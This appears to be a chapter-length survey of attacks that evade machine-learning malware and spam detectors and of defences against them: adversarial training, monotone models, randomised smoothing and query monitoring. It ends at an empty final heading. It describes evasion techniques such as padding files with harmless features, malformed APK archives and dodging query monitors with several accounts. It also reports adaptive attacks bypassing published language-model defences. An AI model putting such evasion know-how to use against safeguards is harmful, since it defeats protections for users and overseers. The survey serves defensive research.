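Fred Cohen, who ran early experiments with computer viruses in 1983, argued that perfect detection is impossible in principle. The argument appears in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) and again in a journal article, *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987). Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself. A perfect detector would take any program at all, always finish, and always answer correctly whether that program is a virus. The proof assumes that such a detector exists and derives a contradiction:

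1. Call the perfect detector *D*, and write a program *C* that contains a copy of *D*.
2. When *C* starts, it runs *D* on *C*'s own code.
3. If *D* returns "virus", *C* stops without infecting anything. If *D* returns "not a virus", *C* infects another program.

In the first case, *C* is harmless and *D* has raised a false alarm. In the second, *C* is a virus and *D* has missed it. *D* is wrong either way, so no perfect detector can exist.

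In *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, Selçuk, Orhan and Batur describe a small gap that Franz Steinparz noticed in this proof in 1991. If the detector were a virus, *C* would infect something just by running it, and the answer "virus" would be correct. A second proof by Cohen avoids this gap by using the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop running. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can answer this question correctly for every program.

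*On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) gives a simple version of this second proof. For any program *P*, we can build a new program that runs *P* and then infects a file. The new program redirects any file changes *P* makes to a temporary copy, so *P* can't infect anything itself. The new program is then a virus exactly when *P* stops. A perfect virus detector could therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Similar proofs cover almost any other interesting behaviour that a defender might want to detect.

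Cohen also noted that a virus writer can disguise a virus by putting harmless instructions between its steps, so the number of variants is "clearly very large". No program can decide in every case whether two programs are variants of the same virus. Chess and White later showed that, in theory, no program can detect some viruses without error, even when an analyst has a sample and understands it completely. Such a virus keeps changing its own code, and for any proposed detector, one of its forms will contain that detector and spread only if the detector classifies that form as not a virus.

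These results rule out only detectors that classify every program correctly, and every product on the market already makes mistakes. A detector could still be right on nearly every file that anyone will ever send. It could also answer "don't know", and a defender could refuse any file that gets this answer. Cohen's program *C* poses no danger to such a defender because it never runs, though the defender may turn away a harmless program.

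Selçuk and colleagues describe a tool of this kind, which Christodorescu and colleagues published in 2005. It compared a program's code with templates of malicious behaviour, such as sending mass email, and returned either "yes" or "don't know". It recognised all 14 tested variants of two email worms, Netsky and Bagle, but none of the 7 variants of a third, Sober, because of a limitation in the prototype. It cleared 97.78% of a set of harmless programs and could not disassemble the rest.

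The proofs also assume a computer with unlimited memory. On a real machine, a defender could in principle run a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state, after which it would loop forever. This is impractical because even 16 kilobytes of memory can be in 2¹³¹⁰⁷² different states, a number with almost 40,000 digits. Versions of the problem that limit a program's length or running time are decidable but often NP-complete, meaning nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. Evans adds that a defender can watch a program as it runs and block harmful actions. No theorem rules out doing this perfectly, provided someone can define the harmful actions precisely enough without also blocking useful ones.

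Supporters of the view can reply that errors matter more when an attacker chooses which programs are misjudged. Cohen's proof shows how to construct, for any given detector, a program that it misjudges. Hard cases of this sort seldom arise by chance, as Pérez-Acle (2026) found in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, a related proof about checking AI-written code, but attackers create them on purpose. Blocking every doubtful file also means blocking harmless ones. If a defender had blocked every program that Christodorescu's tool couldn't disassemble, the false-positive rate would have been 2.22%, more than twenty times the 0.1% that many malware-detection tasks allow. Packing also makes many files hard to analyse, including harmless ones.

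Cohen thought detection could still be useful despite the proof, and proposed accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch most viruses. A defender could look for events that are rare in normal use and raise an alarm when they pass a threshold. Cohen warned that an attacker who knew the threshold could write a virus that stayed below it.

Undecidability is the weakest of the four arguments as applied to trained detectors. The spammer who added "meeting" to a message didn't need a program that contradicts its own detector, and neither did the researchers who evaded Drebin or Cylance. They exploited the detectors' reliance on features that correlate with harmless messages or files, a weakness that would exist even if perfect detection were possible in theory. Cohen's proof shows that any general-purpose detector will make some errors, but not how many or how much work an attacker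 must do to find one.

### When the detector and the phone read a file differently

A detector can only score what its extractor can read. If the victim's device reads the same file differently, an attacker can get past the detector without lowering the model's score for the malicious code.

*Unpacking the Unpackable*, an April 2026 report by the security company Cleafy, documents this problem in Android malware. Android apps come in packages called APKs, which are essentially ZIP archives. The archive describes each file twice, once in a header just before the file and once in a table of contents near the end. In some malicious packages, attackers make the two descriptions conflict. Android's installer can use one description without checking the other, so it tolerates many of these conflicts, and the app installs and runs normally. Many analysis tools expect a well-formed archive, so they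 crash or misread the package.

Cleafy has seen such packages in more than 3,000 malware samples, from families including TeaBot, TrickMo and SpyNote. Its analysts at first couldn't classify one sample, which they later linked to TrickMo, because their tools couldn't process the file. Some samples have a damaged manifest, the file that lists an app's components and the permissions it requests, but Android still accepts it. Permissions are a natural feature for a trained detector to score, but an extractor that can't read the manifest can't supply them.

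The trick was known before 2026. In August 2023, the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reported that the Dutch firm ThreatFabric had found banking malware with corrupted components that Android accepted but popular scanners ignored as invalid. Google responded by updating its malware detection. In 1998, Ptacek and Newsham had described similar attacks on network intrusion detectors, which work because the detector and the target computer interpret the same traffic differently.

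The obvious remedy is to make the detector read the file the same way the phone does. Hatching, the company behind the Triage malware sandbox, found that packages of this type defeated standard analysis tools but installed and ran in an Android virtual machine. A defender who opens the package with Android's own software will therefore get the same contents as the phone. A stricter defender could reject every malformed package, or treat the malformation as a sign of malice. The *EMBER2024* feature set already records such errors for Windows programs.

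Running every app in a virtual machine has the usual sandbox problems of causing delays and missing malware that stays idle. Rejecting malformed packages works only if harmless apps are rarely malformed, and Cleafy gives no figure for that. The company instead released a free tool, Malfixer, that repairs malformed packages so that ordinary analysis tools can read them. Cleafy developed the tool from just over 70 samples and says that it handles all the techniques in the report. The company also asks other analysts to send in new techniques, which suggests that it doesn't expect the current list to stay complete.

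The case is firm evidence that malware authors exploit differences between readers, but weaker evidence about detectors. Cleafy's examples mostly involve tools that analysts use to take apps apart, and the report does not measure how many samples got past a trained detector. It also gives no total to compare with the figure of 3,000, so we can't tell how common the tactic is.

Even so, unlike counting, the argument shows that a complete list of exploits would have to cover the extractor and every other program that handles a file before the model does. A proof that small changes can't alter the model's verdict does not help if the extractor gives the model the wrong features. But the two readers are ordinary programs that engineers can compare or replace with a single shared one, so a defender could plausibly remove this source of exploits for any one file format.

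### New kinds of change

The last argument is that attackers will invent new kinds of edit. It applies to defenders who can't list individual edits but instead list kinds, such as appending text or inserting unused code, and protect the detector against each kind. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2024), in *On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses*, describe two ways an attacker can adapt: tuning the settings of a known attack, or thinking of a new setting, which they call inventing a new "knob". In their view, only people had so far been able to invent new knobs.

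Research on malware shows how a list of exploits grows. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) reviews attacks that add harmless features, fill unused parts of a file, append chosen bytes to the end, or shift the detector's internal representation of a file towards that of harmless software. It then studies a variation that it describes as apparently unexamined before. This attack makes malware resemble one chosen category of harmless program, such as office tools, rather than harmless software in general.

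Whether this attack counts as a new kind of change depends on how broadly the defender defined the old ones. The attack adds entries to the list of system functions that a program declares it will use. A defender who had protected the detector against all additions to that list would already have covered the attack, but one who had protected it only against malware that resembles harmless software in general might not have anticipated it. Examples of new attacks therefore don't show by themselves that a sufficiently broad list of exploits must fail.

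Defenders' claims to have covered an attack tend not to last, and the main evidence for this is the record of published defences. Most of the early cases come from image classifiers. By 2017 Goodfellow and Papernot had described a common flaw called gradient masking in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* Some defences flattened a model's output, which hid the gradient from attackers, much as flat scores had protected the neural networks in the 2013 PDF test. The model still misclassified the same images, and an attacker could find them with a surrogate model.

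In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that defences of this sort gave a false sense of security, and in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke more of them with attacks tailored to each defence. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that such adaptive attacks have bypassed more than 50 published defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported bypassing 12 defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the papers introducing most of these defences had reported near-zero attack success.

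This record doesn't fully support the argument. In most of the image research, everyone had agreed in advance that the attacker could alter each pixel by a small fixed amount and do nothing else. Defences still failed within that limit, often, as Nasr and colleagues note, to variants of simple attacks that researchers already knew. The failures are therefore better evidence that defenders overestimate how well they have covered a known kind of change than that attackers keep finding unknown kinds. In one respect this is worse for defenders, since even a complete list of kinds would not be enough without sound evidence that the detector withstands each of them.

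Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, judge that even the problem of small changes to an image's pixels remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. They think language models have made the problem harder, because any text might be an attack and researchers have no natural limit to place on the changes. Malware detectors fall somewhere between the two cases. An attacker's edits must keep the program working, but no simple measure of size separates these edits from ones that break it.

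Defenders have several reasons to doubt that this history will continue. Researchers have more reason to publish a successful attack than a failed one, so the record overstates how often defences fail. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues call adversarial training a partial exception, since it has remained partly effective against adapted attacks. Evaluation also improved. *Adversarial Alignment* describes public leaderboards that tested image models within a common framework and excluded defences whose obscurity made them hard to evaluate. Defenders can also train a detector on variants they generate themselves, either as working malware or, as Rullo notes, only as feature values.

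But a defender can generate only the variants that somebody has thought to program. In early adversarial training, Goodfellow and Papernot observed that models trained to resist fast, single-step attacks usually resisted new examples of the same attack, but slower attacks with many steps usually fooled them. They compared such defences to a game of whack-a-mole. Leaderboards have a similar limit, because they supply predefined attack settings and a good score shows resistance only to those settings. *Adversarial Alignment* also predicts fewer independent attempts to break language-model defences, because the work is so expensive. If so, a long period without a published attack would be poor evidence that a defence is sound. NIST similarly notes that tests of language models may miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, money or luck would find.

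These failures don't prove that every future list will be incomplete. Goodfellow and Papernot note that the defender seems to have the advantage in cryptography. Under reasonable assumptions, a sender can encrypt a message that an attacker can't read, and those assumptions don't require a list of attacks. In 2017 they considered it an open question whether defenders in machine learning would ever have a similar advantage. One obstacle they identified was the lack of good theoretical tools for describing the inputs that fool a complex model. For malware, a defender would also need a precise description of everything an attacker can do to a program while keeping it harmful.

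## The view that detectors can be hardened and partly proved secure

An engineer can accept that nobody will ever list every exploit and still think the problem is manageable, because a defender can block a whole class of exploits at once, as a detector does when it discards appended bytes before scoring a file. Rullo notes that for some malicious files, there may be no working way to evade a detector. Engineers try to make this true of as many files as possible and to prove it where they can.

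### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model to minimise its average error on the files its makers have collected. Adversarial training minimises the average error on the worst version of each file that an attacker could produce:

minimise over *θ* the average, over training files *x*, of [ the maximum of *L*(*θ*, *x′*) over all *x′* in Δ(*x*) ].

Here *θ* stands for the model's settings and Δ(*x*) for the versions of *x* that the attacker can make. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside them is the defender's. Nobody can solve the two exactly for a real detector, so defenders alternate between them:

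1. Train a detector on labelled files.
2. Attack it and collect the altered malicious files that get through.
3. Add those files to the training data, labelled as malicious, and train again.
4. Attack the new detector, and continue until the attack finds few new files or none.

In the toy mail filter, "meeting" had a negative weight because it was more common in legitimate mail than in spam. Suppose the defender adds evasive spam to the training data until the word is equally common in both. Its weight is then 0, and adding the word no longer helps the spammer. The spammer can still add "agenda", so the defender needs another round of training.

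Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, measured how much the extra rounds matter. They call their method bilevel optimisation, because the defender's problem contains the attacker's. For each of three families of Windows malware they took 250 malicious and 250 harmless files and trained a random forest, a model that takes a vote among many decision trees. The attacker was MAB-malware, a program that tries edits such as appending harmless content or renaming a file's sections and learns which ones work. The share of malicious test files that got past the detector was as follows:

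| Family | No defence | One round of retraining | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

One round of hardening barely helped against DCRat. The attack produced 155 new evasive files in each of three rounds and none after that. Accuracy on unaltered files did not fall for any of the three families.

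These percentages come from about 50 malicious test files per family, so 1.89% is a single file, and zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The study reports that evading the final Strab detector took 3,118 queries on average, but that average must come from the same single file. With about 50 harmless test files per family, the researchers could not have measured a false-positive rate near 0.1%, and they did not set a threshold to achieve one. They used the same program to generate the training and test attacks, and tried no other attack or type of model. Repeated training can evidently make a detector resist the attacks that one program can generate.

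*REPLICANT* tested adversarial training on a larger scale and with a second attack. Its data came from Hypercube, a collection of 224,965 Android apps published on Google Play between 2021 and 2024, about 10% of them malware. The attacker inserted pieces of code from harmless apps, with 3,143 pieces to choose from. A program with full access to the detector chose the pieces, having learned by trial and error which ones lowered the detector's score. The researchers ran 15 rounds and trained a new attacker for each.

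Before hardening, attacks of this sort almost always succeeded. Afterwards, the learned attack got 9.9% of malicious apps past the detector, averaged over seven detectors. Pierazzi and colleagues' attack, which always adds whichever piece of code lowers the score most, got 16.3% through. When the researchers hardened the same detectors against Pierazzi's attack alone, 35.6% of apps evaded detection through that attack and 62.4% through the learned one. Their explanation is that an attack that always takes the best next step keeps reusing a few pieces of code, so the detector's training examples have little variety.

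Hardening lowered the detectors' average F1 in the first month of testing from 80.4 to 74.8. F1, the study's measure of ordinary performance, combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are real and has a maximum of 100. The researchers did not fix a false-positive rate, so we can't tell how the hardened detectors would perform at a rate that a security team could accept. Even after hardening, one of the seven detectors, a neural network called HCC, missed 51.2% of apps altered by Pierazzi's attack. The researchers calculated how each edit would change an app's features but did not build and run every altered app, so some of the counted evasions might have failed on a phone, as happened when Scano and colleagues rebuilt earlier attacks.

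The most important result for the dispute comes from a test in which the defender trained with only half of the code pieces. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but an attacker with all of the pieces succeeded 91.3% of the time. The added pieces were the same kind of edit as those in training, code from harmless apps. The detector was therefore still vulnerable to a class of attack that the defender had correctly identified and trained on with many examples.

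Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, found a similar weakness in two adversarially trained Android detectors. These held up better than other defences when the attacker could alter only a few features, but with no limit on changes, the attack succeeded against them 99.45% and 96.62% of the time. The attack changed feature vectors rather than working apps, so these rates are upper estimates of the real danger. They still agree with the *REPLICANT* result that training on examples of an attack does not block every attack of that kind.

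### Monotone detectors

Some engineers therefore build the protection into the model by making it monotone, which means that its score never falls when a feature's value rises. In symbols, if *x* ≤ *x′* in every feature, then *s*(*x*) ≤ *s*(*x′*). An attacker who only adds content can't lower the score, however much they add and however well they know the model.

To make the toy filter monotone, the defender sets its negative weights to zero. "Prize" still counts 3, "claim" and "urgent" still count 2 each, and the filter still flags any score above 5, but "meeting", "agenda" and "regards" now count 0.

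| Message | Original filter | Monotone filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud with "prize", "claim", "urgent" | 7, flagged | 7, flagged |
| Same fraud plus "meeting", "agenda", "regards" | 4, passes | 7, flagged |
| Same fraud with "prize" misspelt | 4, passes | 4, passes |
| Office mail with "prize", "claim", "urgent", "meeting", "agenda" | 5, passes | 7, flagged |

The change blocks the good-word attack that Lowd and Meek studied, and it needs no list of good words, because no word has a negative weight any more. Misspelling a suspicious word still works as well as before. The filter also now sends a genuine message about a prize committee to the junk folder, as the last row shows. The defender could let that message through by raising the threshold to 7, but then the fraud would pass too. The genuine message contains every suspicious word in the fraud, so no monotone filter that reads only these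 words can flag the fraud and pass the genuine message.

Monotonicity made early malware detectors less effective. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that in one design, by Incer and colleagues, it lowered the detection rate over time by 13%.

A proof of robustness also depends on which features the detector uses. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove that a detector withstands a stated set of edits if none of the edits can lower any feature and the model's score never falls when features rise. Many standard features fail the first condition. For example, an attacker can lower the share of a file's bytes that have a given value by adding other bytes.

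Their experiments show what happens when only the second condition holds. They ran eight attacks on 200 malicious Windows files and counted the files that no attack could disguise. With the standard EMBER features, this was 82.0% of files for an ordinary neural network and only 71.5% for a monotone one. They then chose 40 features by hand that an attacker without the program's source code would struggle to lower, such as the number of sections and of imported functions. With these features, no attack succeeded against the monotone network. But it scored a random malicious file above a random harmless one only 69.0% of the time, compared with 89.9% for an ordinary network using the same features and 50% for guessing.

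Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any detector that withstands a set of edits is equivalent to a monotone detector working on suitably processed features. The proof doesn't show how to process the features, but it suggests looking for combinations of them that an attacker can't lower. Suppose malware can replace a call to the Windows function CreateFile with a call to its near-equivalent CreateFileEx. The count of CreateFile calls falls and the count of CreateFileEx calls rises, but their sum stays the same, so the sum is a safe feature. The toy filter could similarly count "prize" and its misspellings together. A version of their detector that learned such sums from 1,033 example attacks resisted attack for 96.0% of files and ranked malicious files above harmless ones 93.0% of the time. Its resistance is guaranteed only if the training examples include every effect that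 the attacker's edits can have on the features.

### A cheaper monotone design

The most recent design loses considerably less accuracy than earlier ones. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) observe in *More Is Never Less* that linear filters and most neural networks add up the contributions of an app's features, so harmless features can cancel suspicious ones. Their detector instead turns each feature, such as the name of a permission, into a row of 200 numbers and keeps only the largest number in each position across all the app's features. If the largest is 0.9, adding a thousand features with 0.1 in that position leaves it at 0.9. The detector then combines the 200 maxima using weights that can't be negative, so adding features can't lower the final score.

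The test used Hypercube apps from July 2022 to December 2024, and the detectors learned from 400 newly labelled apps each month. Five attacks could each insert up to 100 pieces of harmless code per app, and one used complete knowledge of the model and was tailored to its design. None of the attacks got a detected app past any monotone detector. The proof guarantees this result, so the test mainly checks that the software matches the proof. The attack with full knowledge got at least 95.7% of detected malware past every non-monotone detector except one, where it succeeded with 64.4%.

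The F1 scores without any attack show what the protection costs:

| Type of detector | Ordinary version | Monotone version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (Drebin) | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| Maximum-based design of Herzog and colleagues | 48.1 | 38.4 |

All of the scores are low because the apps changed considerably over the test period. The new monotone detector loses a fifth of its score but still slightly outperforms an ordinary, unprotected neural network. Part of the gain comes from reading more of each app. Detectors usually consider a fixed list of 10,000 features, and on that list, for 32% of malware, a harmless app could contain all the same features. When the detector reads every feature, the figure is 3%.

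Herzog and colleagues also ran a harsher test in which the attacker altered every malicious app and the altered apps entered the monthly retraining data. The linear detector's F1 fell to zero and no unprotected detector scored above 36.7, while the monotone detector stayed at 38.4. Without attacks, the best unprotected detector scored almost ten points higher than the monotone one. The better choice therefore depends on how many malware authors alter their apps to evade the detector.

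### What the proof leaves out

Those who doubt that exploits can be excluded in advance can object that a proof covers only the changes written into it. Herzog and colleagues assume an attacker who only adds content, and their proof does not cover deletion, obfuscation or poisoning of the training data. The proof also assumes that the extractor still extracts everything it did before the attacker's changes. A malformed package of the kind Cleafy documented could hide an app's permissions from the extractor, and the score could then fall even though the attacker had removed nothing.

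Engineers can reply that it is still progress to leave attackers fewer options and state clearly which ones remain. Against a monotone detector, an attacker can no longer lower a file's score by padding it with harmless-looking content, and has to remove or disguise something the malware uses. Gimenez and colleagues point out that off-the-shelf tools can add sections to a program automatically, whereas removing an imported function requires the source code, which criminals who buy malware as a service may not have. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) gives the example of a spam-account detector that can treat an account as less suspicious only when it has more followers, so a spammer has to pay for followers to lower the score.

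The reply is convincing about attackers who work with finished malware and ready-made tools. It is less convincing about malware writers, because they have the source code and many already hide content by packing their programs.

A defender can also prove that a detector withstands more kinds of change. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* uses the fact that a PDF's contents form a tree. One of its guarantees is that an attacker can't make a malicious file pass by deleting content from any two of the main branches. Monotone detectors offer no guarantee against deletion, but this one stops at two branches. Wider guarantees require the detector to flag more variants of each malicious file, some of which resemble harmless files, so they can raise the false-positive rate. The 2021 work offers another compromise, which caps how much features that are easy to change can lower the score.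 If harmless words could take at most 1 off a message's total in the toy filter, the fraud would still score 6 and the filter would flag it.

### Randomised smoothing

Monotone detectors restrict the kind of change and allow any amount of it. Randomised smoothing does the reverse. It allows changes to any feature, in either direction, and certifies that the verdict will survive them up to a certain total size. It works in four steps:

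1. Make many copies of the file's row of features and add random noise to each copy.
2. Run the detector on every copy.
3. Take the majority verdict.
4. Calculate from the size of the majority how far an attacker could move the original row without overturning it.

The last step works because a small change to the file moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old cloud and the new one overlap, so most of the votes must stay the same. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues worked out the exact limit in 2019 for Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve. Let *σ* be the noise level and Φ the function that gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given point. If a share *p* of copies votes "malicious" and the attacker moves the file by a distance *r*, the share can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/*σ*). This reaches one half when *r* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*). The defender has only a sample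 of votes, so a cautious low estimate takes the place of *p*, and the certified radius is

*R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*_low).

Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, illustrate this with 100 copies, of which 90 vote "malicious", and a noise level of 0.3. At 99.9% confidence the true share is at least about 0.77. Φ⁻¹(0.77) is about 0.74, so *R* is 0.3 × 0.74, or about 0.22. (They give slightly higher values, 0.78 and 0.23.)

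The radius is a distance between two rows of features, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker who stayed within 0.22 could change one feature by 0.2 or four features by 0.1 each. Adding a single imported function raises the count of imported functions by 1, so unless the defender has rescaled the features, that one edit exceeds the certified radius. Gimenez and colleagues make the related criticism that malware authors have no reason to keep their changes small, because nobody looks at a program's bytes as they would at an altered image.

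Giri and colleagues applied the method to Windows programs, using 26,452 malicious files and a collection of harmless ones. They divided 2,381 features into groups of about 50. Their detector makes 50 copies of each file. In each copy, it blanks out some groups at random and adds noise to some of the remaining features. It then classifies each copy and decides by vote, so each file requires 50 classifications instead of one. On unaltered files, its accuracy was 99.81%, compared with 99.75% for an ordinary detector.

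The evidence on attacks is less impressive. The researchers altered malware with PyMetaEngine, a tool that rewrites a program's instructions while preserving what it does. The ordinary detector caught 99.80% of the altered files and the smoothed one 99.86%, so the attack rarely evaded either. A clear difference appeared only when the researchers also corrupted the features at random. With 40% of feature groups corrupted, the ordinary detector caught 84.14% of the malware and the smoothed one 99.60%. But random corruption is much milder than a search for the most damaging change, and smoothing trains the detector on similar corruption.

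The certificate covers any combination of feature changes within its radius, but Giri and colleagues don't translate that radius into edits to a file, so a defender can't tell which edits it covers. With a noise level of 0.3, even a unanimous vote of 50 copies certifies a radius of less than 0.3. The certificate's formula holds for Gaussian noise on every feature, but their detector mostly blanks out groups of features and adds noise to only a minority. They don't prove that the formula also holds for this mixture, so the guarantee is uncertain even within the stated radius.

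Other versions of smoothing do give guarantees about files. Giri and colleagues mention DRSM, a detector from 2023 that certifies files against changes to one continuous stretch of bytes. It cuts the file into windows, classifies each one separately and takes the majority result. Suppose it classifies 15 of 20 windows as malicious, and the attacker can rewrite a stretch no longer than one window. That stretch overlaps at most two windows, so at least 13 are still classified as malicious and the overall result doesn't change. The certificate doesn't cover edits made throughout the file.

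Certificates tend to be conservative as well as narrow. In tests on network intrusion detection, *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that measured robustness exceeded the certified figure every time, by up to 30 percentage points. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the measured one leaves out traffic the detector misjudged before any attack. The tests also used attacks prepared on a surrogate model, and stronger attacks might have narrowed the gap.

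### Watching for attackers who probe

A defender who runs a detector as an online service can also look for attacks in progress. An attacker who uses the detector to search for an evasion sends it many similar versions of a file. Query monitoring records past queries and compares each new one with them. An early system by Chen and colleagues measured the average distance between a query and the most similar earlier ones from the same account, and cancelled the account if the distance was too small. An attacker can get round this by opening several accounts, but a later system, Blacklight, compares queries from all users.

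*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) notes that harmless queries can also be similar. Successive frames from a security camera are nearly identical, so a monitor may flag them. A software company that scans every new build of its program would presumably have the same problem.

Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, argue that monitors designed for images do poorly on malware, where attackers change whole features instead of making small changes to pixels. Their system uses several signals, including how close a query is to earlier ones, which features recent queries share, and how unusual the query is. Another model combines these signals to predict whether an attack is in progress. They report that this cut the evasion rate of query attacks on Android and Windows detectors by at least 80%, and that an attacker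 with full knowledge of the system could not achieve significant evasion.

Monitoring can only catch attackers whose activity the defender can observe. Rashid and Such considered attackers who might send thousands of queries. The attack in *REPLICANT*, published three years later, needed an average of 7.4 queries per file, and 3.6 when its surrogate closely matched the target. An attacker who owns a copy of the product, as Skylight's researchers did with Cylance, doesn't need to send the defender any queries.

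### Keeping a hardened detector up to date

Drift complicates all of these defences, because retraining on newly labelled files can undo the hardening. In the three-year *REPLICANT* test, monthly retraining raised the success rate of attacks designed against the original hardened detectors from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding one round of adversarial training to each monthly update reduced the rate to 0.6% and lowered F1 by less than one point.

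In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested a detector on Windows malware from 2024, when between 27% and 50% of each month's families were new. The detector turns each file into an image. They trained it on a fixed set of malware from the spring and 500 labelled files from the latest month, aiming to find patterns that old and new files share. They tested each monthly version on the following month's malware, with thresholds set for false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. Without hardening, it caught about 70% of malware on average.

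They attacked it in two ways. One attack used full knowledge of the model to make small changes to every pixel of the image, without checking that the result corresponded to a working program. The other, MalGuise, rerouted internal calls in actual programs, with access only to the detector's score.

| Training | Pixel attack succeeds | MalGuise succeeds | Malware caught without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
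| No hardening | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Hardened against pixel changes | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| Hardened against MalGuise, new files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Hardened against MalGuise, old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

The results support the engineers in one respect. Hardening against an attack on real programs more than halved the attack's success and barely reduced detection, though each monthly update took about 46 minutes of computing instead of 14. Attacking the older malware as well took more than 18 hours per update and ruined ordinary detection. But hardening against either kind of attack gave little protection against the other. Even within one kind of attack, detectors hardened against small pixel changes did poorly against larger ones, which succeeded 75.9% of the time against the best of these detectors.

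The pixel attack's 100% success rate overstates the practical danger, because many of the altered images may not correspond to any program. But the test also favored the detectors, because Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine versions they compared had caught, which tends to be the most obvious malware. They also had no dates for their harmless files and assumed harmless software doesn't change, so the study can't show whether false alarms increase over time.

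They propose running several detectors side by side, each hardened against a different attack, and flagging a file if any of them does. An attacker would then have to evade all of them with the same file. But the false alarms would add up. Two detectors that each flag 0.5% of harmless files could together flag up to 1%, ten times what many malware-detection tasks allow.

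## The view that real attackers take simpler routes

Hardening a detector takes computing time and usually makes it miss some malware or raise more false alarms. Many people who run detectors for a living doubt that hardening is worthwhile, because the attackers they meet rarely calculate anything about a model. These attackers guess, reuse tricks that have worked before, or bypass the model. Practitioners therefore argue that a defender should secure the whole system around the model and devote the most resources to the most likely attacks.

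Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made this case on Twitter in July 2022, in an exchange with Battista Biggio, who had led the 2013 attack on PDF detectors. Berlin argued that cybercrime is a business, and that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no telltale pattern in common, rather than calculating an evasion. Berlin bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if criminals used them at scale, and saw no reason to prioritize them when so many more common attacks already got through. Biggio answered that the edits in these attacks, such as adding sections to a program, are legitimate, and that the research was meant to show that some kinds of model are much less secure than people think, not to beat a complete antivirus product.

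*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reprints this exchange and concludes that the two sides had different attackers in mind. Companies worry most about large-scale attacks, while researchers tend to picture a subtle intruder. The paper, whose authors include employees of Meta and Norton, explains the practitioners' view at length and supports it with cases.

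### Cases from practice

Facebook's system for detecting spam has four layers. The first looks for automation, such as scripts that post. The second checks whether an account is fake or stolen, and the third checks the account's behaviour, such as how fast it acts and whom it contacts. Only the fourth classifies the content of the post. Research on spam often assumes instead that a single model classifies the post and that the spammer sees the result at once.

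A spammer has to get past all four layers, and usually can't tell which one blocked a post. Facebook may ban the account, demand a CAPTCHA or wait, so the same post can bring different responses. The first layer also stops the rapid, repeated queries that many published attacks depend on. The case shows that attackers face a harder task than most papers assume, but it doesn't show how much harder, because it gives no figures for how much spam still gets through.

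The researchers looked for real evasion in phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022, a commercial detector built from several image models analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 of them to human analysts because it could not classify them with confidence. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). Sixteen pages left the name out. Phishers have used similar tricks for decades to stop software from reading the text in an image.

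None of these tricks requires a gradient, though the researchers admit that they can't prove how any of the pages were made. The study is good evidence that crude tricks are common, but only weak evidence that calculated attacks are rare, because its sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about. A calculated attack that worked well would produce a page that the detector confidently passed as harmless, and the sample could not include such a page.

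The third case is a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Contestants could see each detector's score. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors:

| Place | Queries | Time and method |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | two people with deep knowledge of web pages, finished on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | finished on day 41 |
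| 3rd | 608 | one person, finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | automated, probably with little human effort |

The organisers ranked these teams by number of queries, which researchers often use to measure the effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues object that this leaves out the attacker's time and skill, since the winners needed far more of both than the person who came third. That criticism is fair, but the table is also evidence against the idea that attackers will always prefer manual tricks. The automated attack may have taken the least work of the four, and defenders can't rely on the large number of queries it needs to deter attackers unless they limit queries.

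An appendix also describes a 2020 competition on Windows malware. Entrants first built detectors that had to catch at least 90% of malware while flagging at most 1% of harmless files. The winning detector combined signatures, a trained model and a check for attackers probing it, and it stopped 77% of the malware that attackers later submitted. The winning attackers still got all 50 of their malicious programs past every detector by embedding each one inside another program.

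### What the research left out

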